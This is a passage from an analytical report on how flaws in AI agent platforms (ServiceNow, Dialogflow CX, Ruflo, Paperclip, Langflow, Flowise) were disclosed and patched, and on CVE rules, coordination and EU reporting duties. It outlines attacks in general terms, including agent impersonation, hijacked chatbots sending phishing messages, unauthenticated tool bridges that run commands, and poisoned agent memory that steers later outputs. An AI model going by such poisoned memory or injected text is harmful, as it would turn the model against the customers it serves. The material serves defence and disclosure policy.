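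The Stack also wrote that ServiceNow "belatedly allocated" the CVE number in January. The number's reservation date, two days before the fix, suggests that ServiceNow delayed only its publication. This isn't certain, because CNAs can reserve numbers in batches and assign them to particular flaws later.

Accounts conflict on whether ServiceNow updated every hosted instance. AppOmni told hosted customers that they didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News, reporting on the January advisory, wrote that ServiceNow had updated "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October, and CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also uses the word "most". In the CVE record, ServiceNow wrote only that it had deployed an update to "hosted instances", which could mean all of them.

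According to the next sentence of the record, ServiceNow had "also" provided updates to self-hosted customers, partners and "hosted customers with unique configurations". This resolves most of the conflict, because the last group accounts for the difference between "the majority" and all. The change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-12420* has this wording from the first day, so ServiceNow didn't add it later as a correction.

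ServiceNow most likely updated ordinary hosted instances itself in October and supplied the update separately to hosted customers with unique configurations. It hasn't explained what counts as a unique configuration, how many customers had one, or when the last of them received the fix. It is also unclear from the word "provided" whether those customers had to install the update. AppOmni's advice was therefore right for most hosted customers but too broad. ServiceNow's own advisory, quoted in Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026), asked both "hosted and self-hosted customers" to read it carefully.

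Self-hosted customers, and partners running their own copies, had to install the update or upgrade two applications:

| Application | Fixed versions |
|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.1.18 or later, or 5.2.19 or later |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.2 or later, or 4.0.4 or later |

AppOmni says the flaw in Now Assist AI Agents began with version 5.0.24, but ServiceNow's vulnerability record starts at 5.0.26. One of the record's two ranges also runs from 5.0.26 to 5.2.18, which includes 5.1.18, a version that contains the fix. A scanner that relied on the record could have missed a vulnerable installation and flagged a repaired one. The NVD's analysis on 27 January, fifteen days after publication, gave ranges that avoid both problems. NIST might not have done that analysis under its newer policy.

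### Whether January was too late

According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the long interval was to give customers who ran their own installations time to update. The wait was unremarkable by the usual deadlines. AppOmni's technical account was due about 83 days after its report, a week before a 90-day deadline. Project Zero's rule would have allowed publication of the technical details on 29 November, 30 days after the fix, and the CERT Coordination Center's 45-day deadline would have fallen on 7 December.

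A later ServiceNow flaw illustrates the risk the company faced in disclosing one. CVE-2026-6875 let a stranger run code on the platform. An expert quoted by SC Media says that the firm Searchlight Cyber reported it on 1 April 2026 and that ServiceNow fixed its hosted instances almost immediately. The public advisory came on 13 July. According to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*, Searchlight published technical details on the day ServiceNow announced the patches, and reports of attacks followed within days. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) mentions those reports in an update of 20 July.

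BodySnatcher would have been at least as tempting to attackers, since the same secret worked everywhere. If AppOmni had published on 30 October, anyone could have tried the attack on every self-hosted installation that hadn't been updated, and on any hosted ones ServiceNow had missed. Nobody has reported such attacks since January either, so the delay may have helped prevent them.

The case for earlier publication is stronger for the CVE record than for the technical account. A security team that tracks flaws by CVE number and missed ServiceNow's email, perhaps because it went to another department, had no record to find until 12 January. AppOmni's technical account was due two days later, which left self-hosted customers who depend on public records almost no time to update before the details came out.

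Customers also needed to find out whether anyone had used the flaw before October. Costello described some signs of an attack to TechInformed, but only after the disclosure in January. By then, a company that kept its logs for two months had deleted those from before October. Some people with a legitimate interest never received the October email, such as companies deciding whether to buy the product and researchers looking for the same mistake in competing products.

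It would have been better for ServiceNow to publish the CVE record within a few weeks of the fix, listing the fixed versions without explaining the method, and to leave AppOmni's post until January. Even a short record could help attackers. In its January description, ServiceNow said that a stranger could impersonate another user, and a skilled attacker with copies of the old and new versions could compare them to find out how. But ServiceNow had already given the update to self-hosted customers and partners, any of whom could make that comparison, so delaying the record kept the method at most partly secret. Earlier publication would have slightly reduced that secrecy for self-hosted customers but given them a much better chance of noticing the update.

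ServiceNow had to plan for the same mix of customers again in August 2026, when it published four CVEs together, three of them critical. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* reports that customers in ServiceNow's patching programme received the updates automatically and that the researchers were free to publish, so details could appear soon. Self-hosted customers had to install the updates themselves, and once the flaws were announced, they needed to do so before attackers could exploit them.

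### CVE numbers for flaws nobody has to patch

BodySnatcher would probably have received a CVE number under any version of the rules, because some customers had copies to update. For most of the CVE Program's history, a flaw that existed only on a provider's servers usually did not get a number, because the program served organisations that patched their own software, and they had nothing to patch in a hosted service. Under the rules in force from 2020, a provider could assign a number to a flaw in its own hosted service only if customers or other parties had to act to resolve it.

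A practical reason for this was that security teams must spend time reading and dismissing even entries that require no action. But without numbers, customers had no reliable way to compare providers' records or to learn that their data had been exposed for a year. This concerned researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz and elsewhere, who started a public database of cloud flaws in 2022.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install or change. New CVE rules took effect in August, and Google Cloud made a similar commitment for critical flaws in November. EchoLeak received a CVE number under Microsoft's policy, although Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

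CNAs may not refuse to assign a CVE number because of the type of technology, and this rule covers cloud services as well as AI. Under the current rules, CNAs should also disclose a flaw and assign it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess their own risk. When a flaw affects only hosted services, the CNA adds the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" so that security teams can filter out entries for which they have nothing to install.

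Google has gone further than its 2024 commitment required in at least two cases. Both involved Dialogflow CX, its service for building chatbots and other conversational agents:

| Flaw | Severity | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12952: some developers could gain access to the wider project | High | February 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-13427: strangers could use restricted chat agents | Medium (6.9) | 20 August 2025 | 18 December 2025 |

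INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) and *CVE-2025-13427* (2025), which reproduce the CVE records, say that customers don't need to do anything. Neither flaw was critical, so Google could have left both without CVE numbers, but it published the first about ten months after the fix and the second after 120 days. Customers didn't need that time to install anything, so these delays are harder to defend than ServiceNow's.

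### Rogue Agent and the missing evidence

*Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data-security firm Varonis, describes a third flaw in Dialogflow CX, which let someone with permission to edit one agent take control of others in the same customer's project. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis published its account on 7 July.

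Dialogflow lets developers add their own code, called Code Blocks, to an agent. Google ran all the Code Blocks in a customer's project in one shared environment on its own servers. An attacker's Code Block could alter a file that this environment used to run the others. The attacker could then read conversations with every agent in the project that used Code Blocks and make those agents send any message, such as a request to re-enter a password. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reported the danger to companies' customers, who would have had no reason to doubt a message from a company's own chatbot.

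The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) points out that attackers first needed edit rights and that agents without Code Blocks weren't affected. Varonis calls the flaw critical, but its rating under CVSS 3.1 depends on whether the damage crosses a security boundary. If an attacker starts with low privileges and can read and alter conversations, the score is 9.6 (critical) when it does and 8.1 (high) when it doesn't. Varonis gives no CVE number for the flaw. Under a policy that promises CVE numbers only for critical flaws, whether a flaw gets one can depend on this same question, which Microsoft and the NVD answered differently for EchoLeak.

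Google took about seven months to complete its repair, far longer than ServiceNow's week. Redesigning a shared environment is probably a bigger job than replacing a secret and removing an agent. But in this case, it would have been useful for customers to review who had permission to edit their agents in the meantime. Google could have recommended this without revealing the flaw, because it is ordinary advice.

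Once the flaw was public, Varonis and Google recommended that customers look for suspicious changes to their agents. Varonis suggests three checks:

- search the logs for edits made by unusual users, from unusual addresses or at unusual times;
- search for failed requests, whose error messages might come from malicious code;
- read through the Code Blocks now in place.

None of these would reliably find the attack. Google's logs didn't record the change to the shared file or the code that the attacker put there. The attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards, so the third check would catch only what Varonis calls "a sloppy attacker". Stolen data left from Google's servers, not the customer's network, so the customer's monitoring would probably have missed it too.

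The first check is the best, because the attacker had to edit an agent at least once. If a customer has complete logs showing only two edits in the period, and the developer who made them remembers both, it can be fairly confident that it wasn't attacked. A customer with dozens of developers and hundreds of edits can't be that confident, because edits made from a developer's stolen account during office hours would look like the developer's own.

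Many customers won't have complete logs. Varonis's search relies on records of data writes, which are off by default for most services, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Google Cloud keeps these logs for 30 days unless a customer changes the setting. With that limit, a company that had turned the logs on and read about the flaw on 7 July could look back only to early June, although the flaw had been open since at least the previous November.

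Google was better placed to investigate, since it ran the environment and may have had records of altered files or outgoing traffic that customers never see. Varonis said it was not aware of any attacks before the fix, but this is not very informative because Varonis could observe only its own test project. Customers would have learned much more from a statement by Google about what it had searched, and how far back, than from a list of checks that the attack could evade.

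### What a useful notice would contain

ISO/IEC 29147 lists what belongs in an advisory, including an identifier, the affected products, a description, the impact, the severity, the remedy and a contact. That is enough for someone who has to install an update, but customers of a hosted agent mostly need to know whether the flaw affected them before the provider fixed it.

| Item | What it would have meant for BodySnatcher |
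|---|---|
| Whether this customer was exposed | Whether the vulnerable connections were active in the customer's instance |
| The period of exposure | From the installation of the first vulnerable version to the exact time of the fix |
| What an attacker needed | An employee's email address and no account |
| What the agent could do | Create records in any table, including user accounts |
| What the provider searched | Which logs, for which signs, over which dates |
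| What the logs can't show | That the person in a conversation was an impostor |
| What the customer can check | New accounts with outside email addresses, and administrators' activity from unfamiliar network addresses |
| What the customer still has to do | Install an update if the instance has a unique configuration, and switch off unneeded agents |
| Identifier and full severity vector | CVE-2025-12420, with the separate ratings as well as the 9.3 |

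Providers have the most reason to leave out the row on the limits of the logs. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether somebody "spoofed" the user. An administrator who read them after an attack would see what looked like a colleague asking an agent to create an account. The signs he suggests looking for are better, but they are based on the attack he demonstrated. An attacker who had the agent change existing records wouldn't have left a new account behind. If a notice listed only these signs, a customer who found none of them could wrongly conclude that no attack had happened.

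A provider that says "We have no evidence of exploitation" could mean that it searched complete records and found nothing, or that the attack left no records to search. For BodySnatcher, ServiceNow said only that it wasn't aware of any attacks on customers' instances. It would be clearer to say something like "We have records of every request to this connection since 1 August, and none came from an unknown address", or "We can't tell whether anyone used this flaw before 30 October." The second statement is unpleasant to publish, but a hospital or a bank could use it to decide whether to reset passwords and review its accounts without waiting for proof of an attack.

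ServiceNow handled the June 2026 flaw better in one respect: it opened individual support cases with the customers whose data someone had successfully queried. TechInformed reports that those customers still had to determine which tables and fields the queries had returned, and whether these held passwords or other credentials. Customers of a hosted agent would similarly need a list of the actions the agent took during the period, with the account it used for each and the data it read. The provider often has the only complete copy of this list, and should send each affected customer their part with the notice, before the logs expire.

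A notice this detailed would help attackers if some customers still had to update. In that case, the provider can send the log checks to customers privately and publish a shorter notice, knowing that the private one may leak. Google did not have this problem with Dialogflow CX because no vulnerable copies remained after June.

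## Disclosing a flaw in agent software that customers run themselves

When customers run agent software themselves, a fix protects them only once they install it. When the vendor announces the fix, customers learn that they need to update, but attackers also learn which versions are still vulnerable. In an open-source project, even an unannounced fix is public, because anyone can compare the new code with the old.

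Many tools for building and running agents are open source, and their maintainers seldom know who uses them. ServiceNow could email its customers about BodySnatcher and withhold the public record for 74 days. But when people download a project without registering, its maintainers have no list of users to email, so the public notice is usually the only one.

### Four flaws and their dates

Ruflo coordinates groups of coding agents, and Paperclip manages teams of agents meant to run a business. Langflow and Flowise let people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Each of the four tools had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the machine where it was installed.

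| Flaw | Score | Fix | Advisory or CVE record | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruflo, CVE-2026-59726 | 10.0 | About 1 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None on record by 21 November 2026 |
| Paperclip, CVE-2026-41679 | 10.0 | 16 April 2026 | 10 or 23 April 2026 | None reported |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | Development build 1.9.0.dev8 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 10.0 | September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Early April 2026 |

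Noma Security (2026) found the Ruflo flaw and reported it on 30 June with a working demonstration, and the project released a fix within 24 hours. Ruflo's agents reach their tools through the MCP bridge, which accepted requests without a login and, by default, was open to every network the machine was connected to. The bridge gave access to 233 tools, including one that runs commands, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*. Much of the fix was a change to safer defaults, which helps explain why it was released so quickly.

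Noma announced the flaw on 29 July, but the CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), had already named the unprotected bridge and the command tool on 9 July. Attackers who read CVE records could therefore have learned of the flaw 20 days before customers who relied on the news. Noma's announcement also advertised its security platform, but it was probably the first warning many Ruflo users saw. OffSeq (2026), a service that tracks vulnerabilities, had no evidence of attacks by 21 November, although a public exploit collection had added attack code on 11 November.

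Sagi Layani of Oasis Security found the Paperclip flaws. According to *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), an attacker could register without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a lasting credential. That credential let them import a "company", Paperclip's word for a set of agents and their settings. Creating a company required administrator rights, but importing one didn't. The imported settings could include a command, which Paperclip ran when the attacker woke the agent. None of these steps required misleading a language model.

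Layani reported his findings privately before publishing them but doesn't give the date of that report, so outsiders can't work out how long Paperclip took to respond. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the advisory to 10 April, six days before Field Effect's date for the fix. If the advisory was public from the start, customers were exposed for those six days with no fix to install. But 10 April could also be the date of a draft that the maintainers kept private until the fix was ready.

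The CVE record, MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), followed on 23 April and contained an error. Its description gives 2026.416.0 as the first safe version, which agrees with Layani, but the field that scanners read marks only versions before 2026.410.0 as vulnerable. A scanner that relied on that field could report a vulnerable copy as safe.

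Layani lists the other two Paperclip flaws with only GitHub advisory numbers, not CVE numbers. One, scored 8.3, was a set of missing access checks that exposed data. The other, scored 9.6, affected the mode that developers use on their own computers. A malicious web page could make the browser send requests to the copy of Paperclip on the same machine, and Paperclip treated every local request as the administrator's. The score is below 10.0 because the developer had to open the page. A company may find this flaw harder to clear up than the one on its servers, because its security team may not know which developers have installed Paperclip.

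Langflow's users had the least time before attacks began. The security firm Sysdig set up decoy servers running the vulnerable version within hours of the advisory. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attack came just under 20 hours after the advisory's publication, and an attacker began taking stored secrets just under five hours later. Nobody had published attack code. Sysdig concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable address and explained how to inject code there.

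Sysdig watched attacks on its own decoys, so its post doesn't show that any customer lost data, even though its headline says attackers compromised "Langflow AI pipelines". It recorded six source addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical requests and the other two delivered stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two operators. Two operators can still do a lot of harm if they scan the whole internet automatically.

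BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* lists the fixed version as 1.9.0.dev8, a development build that many companies would hesitate to run on a server they depend on. Sysdig advised anyone without a patched version to block the vulnerable address or turn off the feature behind it.

Flowise users had more than six months to update before the attacks began. The firm VulnCheck, quoted in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, saw the first attacks come from a single internet address. It counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, but some of those had already been updated, so the number still vulnerable was probably smaller.

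Public sources on the Flowise flaw conflict. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) lists only version 3.0.5 as affected, while SecurityWeek reports that earlier versions are vulnerable too. The 10.0 score is based on a vector that lists no privileges required, but Flowise's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, tells customers that an attacker needs an API token, a credential that lets one program use another. Changing Privileges Required to "low" reduces the score only to 9.9, so the score barely distinguishes a flaw that anyone can exploit from one that only token holders can.

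Attackers targeted the flaw with the lowest CVSS score of the four within a day, so the scores don't explain which flaws they attacked first. Four cases are too few to show what does. Differences in detection may be part of the explanation, because Sysdig built decoys for Langflow, and attacks on a tool without decoys can go unseen.

Sysdig also cites figures showing that, for software in general, the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, while the median organisation takes about 20 days to install a patch. The time to attack can cover only flaws that somebody attacked, which excludes flaws like Ruflo's, but customers can't know on the day of publication whether theirs will be attacked. If Langflow's users patch at the usual pace, well over half were still vulnerable when the first attack came.

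### How much to publish, and in what order

A vaguer Langflow advisory would have slowed attackers a little, though a skilled one could have found the vulnerable address by reading the code change. It would also have hurt defenders, who had to know that address to block it. A better remedy is for a project to put the fix into a stable release before publishing the explanation. The project can also announce the date of an important security release some days ahead without describing the flaw, as the encryption project OpenSSL does, so that customers have someone ready to install it.

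Ruflo's fix came out about eight days before its CVE record. It is unclear how much this helped, because maintainer Reuven Cohen described the flaw in full in his release notes, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026). If he published the notes with the release, attackers could read them at the start of July, before most customers had any reason to look.

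The finders' own accounts came later. Noma waited about four weeks after the fix, close to the 30 days that Google's Project Zero allows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* dates Layani's research to 4 August, 110 days after the fix. Waiting that long does little for customers who never heard about the flaw in April, and Paperclip's CVE record had already outlined the attack. A finder who delays the technical account should still publicise the need to update as soon as there is a fix.

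### Why an update may not end the compromise

An update fixes the flaw but doesn't undo what an attacker did before the customer installed it. In Ruflo, an attacker could read the keys that the customer's agents use to pay for AI models, and run their own agents at the customer's expense. They could also add a false entry to AgentDB, the memory Ruflo's agents learn from. Cohen warned that such an entry "steers future AI outputs", and installing version 3.16.3 doesn't remove it.

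The false entry could name a software package the attacker controls as the company's usual choice for handling logins. Ruflo's coding agents might add that package to new programs months later, after the security team has closed the case. Noma's announcement doesn't give figures on how often a planted entry changes an answer, so the size of this danger is unknown.

Noma and Ruflo's maintainers recommend several steps besides the update, and their order matters:

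1. Block outside access to the bridge and the database, and cancel the old keys.
2. Rebuild the containers, the packages in which Ruflo runs, from a clean copy, because the attacker may have left a hidden program behind.
3. Issue new keys. If the customer did this before rebuilding, the hidden program could read them.
4. Search the agents' memory and the stored conversations for tampering.

Security teams do the first three after any serious break-in. The fourth is harder because a false entry in the memory may look like any other lesson the agents have learned, and a virus scanner won't detect it. If the memory keeps no reliable record of who wrote each entry, someone has to judge every entry by its content. Restoring a backup helps only if it was made before the exposure began, and a default Ruflo installation may have been exposed from its first day. A small company would often do better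 to delete the memory and let the agents learn again.

SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* calls the persistent tampering a new class of risk, which is partly right. Attackers have long left hidden accounts and programs behind, and the Langflow attackers took credentials that would have kept working after an update. With agents, attackers can also tamper with a store of ordinary-looking text that influences later actions.

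No CVSS base metric records whether an agent's memory stays poisoned after the software is fixed. Ruflo's "high" rating for integrity covers the change to the memory, but the rating would be the same if the memory were erased every night. Ruflo's record uses CVSS version 3.1, which lacks the supplemental metrics for recovery and response. That version's adjustment for an official fix would lower Ruflo's score from 10.0 to 9.5, even for a customer whose agents are still working from a poisoned memory. AIVSS does rate an agent's memory, but it can't raise Ruflo's score, which is already at the maximum.

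The advisory therefore has to explain the clean-up in words. Ruflo's CVE record mentions the poisoning, then gives the new version as the fix. A customer who read only that record could update without realizing they still had to clean up.

### When many products share one flaw

Ruflo's maintainer could fix his product alone, but coordination is much harder when the flaw is in a library or protocol that many products use. GCVE's *CWE-350 Reliance on Reverse DNS Resolution for a Security-Critical Action* includes a May 2026 advisory for dynoxide, a program that a malicious web page could reach in much the same way as it could reach Paperclip. Much of the fault was in rmcp, a library for the Model Context Protocol. Dynoxide used rmcp only through another component, and a company can depend on a library in this way without having chosen it.

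The dispute over Anthropic's official MCP kits was similar. BeyondMachines lists separate CVE numbers for GPT Researcher, Agent Zero and other products affected by the behaviour that OX Security reported. Separate numbers make sense if each product's developers made their own mistake in exposing the setting. But a customer who looks up one number may not learn that other tools on the same server have the same weakness, and a product that nobody has examined has no number.

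FIRST published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for flaws that affect several vendors. It distinguishes upstream vendors, who make a component, from downstream vendors, who build it into their products. It advises vendors to establish contacts upstream and downstream before they need them, agree on a publication date, and plan for a leak. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can act as a neutral party, and its online system, VINCE, lets the finder and all the affected vendors discuss a case together.

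Suppose a finder discovers the web-page flaw in a widely used MCP library. A sensible order would be:

1. The finder tells the library's maintainers privately, because only they can repair it at the source. If they don't reply, or if the flaw clearly affects many companies, the finder brings in CERT/CC.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and check whether the protocol's official kits in other programming languages have it too. If so, the people responsible for those kits have to join before anyone publishes, since a fix to one kit would reveal the flaw in the rest.
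3. The maintainers write a fix, and the coordinator shows it to a small group of downstream vendors. Priority should go to products that many people have exposed to the internet and to hosted services, which can install the fix before publication.
4. Everyone publishes on the agreed day. The library's advisory gives the fixed library version, and each product's advisory gives the fixed product version, because most customers know the product and have never heard of the library.
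5. The coordinator and the national response teams pass the warning on to vendors who weren't in the group. Customers update, and replace credentials where an attacker could have reached them.

In the third step, including more vendors protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each vendor has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent for a group of five and 33 per cent for a group of twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰). The vendors left out are mostly small projects, and they learn of the flaw when attackers do. That is unfair to them and their users, but telling hundreds of projects in advance would amount to publishing early. If attacks begin before the agreed date, the group should publish at once with whatever protective advice it has.

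This order does not suit a flaw in a model, because there may be no complete fix to wait for. If one style of injected text works on models from several companies, each company can train its own models to resist it, but only with partial success, and nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model. The coordinator should tell the makers of agent products nearly as early as the model companies, because product makers can remove a tool or require confirmation. An embargo that lasts until models stop following injected text may never end, so the coordinator should base the publication date on when those protections are in place.

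### The proposal for a shared disclosure centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argued that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI should work more as it does for software. It proposed a standard report for people who find flaws, with fields such as the system's version, how to reproduce the behaviour and the policy it violates. It also proposed that AI companies run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Its third proposal was a central body that would pass each report on to every company and public authority that might need it.

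The case for the central body is strongest for flaws that transfer from one model to another. If a finder tells only one company about such a flaw, its competitors' customers remain exposed, and finders rarely have the time or contacts to tell many companies separately. A standard form that recorded the number of attempts and successes would also help with injections that work only some of the time.

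The proposal's main weakness is its breadth. Longpre and colleagues count safety problems and other undesirable behaviour as flaws, as well as security breaches. CERT/CC can ask whether a flaw damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a centre that also accepted reports of biased or offensive answers would have to settle policy disputes. It would also receive many poor reports, as Google's open-source bounty did. A single store of unrepaired flaws in the most capable AI systems would be a very attractive target for spies.

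These objections are reasons to start more narrowly. A centre could forward only reports of flaws that plausibly affect more than one company and let an attacker take an action or obtain data. It could share the attack method only with companies that need it to test their systems, and tell everyone else that a report exists.

Some companies have since built the parts of the disclosure process that they can run alone. The newer AI bounties at Google and OpenAI let finders report more kinds of flaws, but each bounty sends the report to only one company. CERT/CC remains the obvious place to report a flaw that spans several agent products, though its methods suit a faulty library much better than a weakness that every model shares.

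### The duty to report attacks in the EU

All the arrangements described so far are voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. Manufacturers report through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team.

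| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, with the EU countries where the product is available, if known |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A final report on severity, impact, the fix and, if known, the attacker |

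The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Separate rules with similar first deadlines cover severe incidents, such as a break-in at the manufacturer that endangers its product.

Exploitation triggers the reporting duty, whatever the flaw's severity score. The duty would not have applied to the 10.0 flaws in Ruflo and Paperclip, because nobody has reported attacks on them. Langflow's flaw, rated 9.3, is a closer case, although it predates the duty. If the duty had been in force and Langflow's makers had learned of the attacks from Sysdig's post of 19 March 2026, they would have had to send an early warning by 20 March and a fuller notification by 22 March. They could have objected that the victims were decoys set up to attract attackers. The better reading is that the duty would still apply, because a decoy's owner expects attacks but doesn't authorise them, and the same attackers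 were presumably trying real servers.

The Act applies to manufacturers, meaning anyone who develops a product and markets it under their own name as part of a commercial activity, even if the product is free or the company is outside the EU. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale before the Act's other requirements begin. A company that makes money from its open-source tool will usually count as a manufacturer. The Act does not cover volunteers who publish an agent tool and make no money from it.

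The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support commercially used projects without selling them. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and they don't face fines. But the articles on stewards and on fines apply only from 11 December 2027. On a literal reading, the reporting duty currently binds only manufacturers, and nobody can yet be fined under the Act for ignoring it.

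The Act covers hosted services only in part. It includes remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the server behind a phone app, if the manufacturer is responsible for that software. A service that people use entirely through a browser generally isn't a product under the Act, though other EU rules may require its provider to report incidents. ServiceNow's platform, for example, seems to be a product when a customer installs it but probably isn't when ServiceNow hosts it. An attack on a hosted copy could still trigger the Act's reporting duty if the self-hosted edition contained the same flaw.

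In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that rapid reporting would tell many governments about unpatched flaws. Officials could leak the information, or intelligence agencies could use it. The final text lets response teams delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The objection is weaker for flaws already being exploited, because at least one attacker already knows about them.

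From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will also have to report it to the component's maintainers. That should help libraries like rmcp, whose maintainers can't count on every product maker to tell them about problems.

The notifications are not public, so outsiders will learn slowly how well the reporting duty works. ENISA must report on trends every two years, and its first report is due by September 2028.
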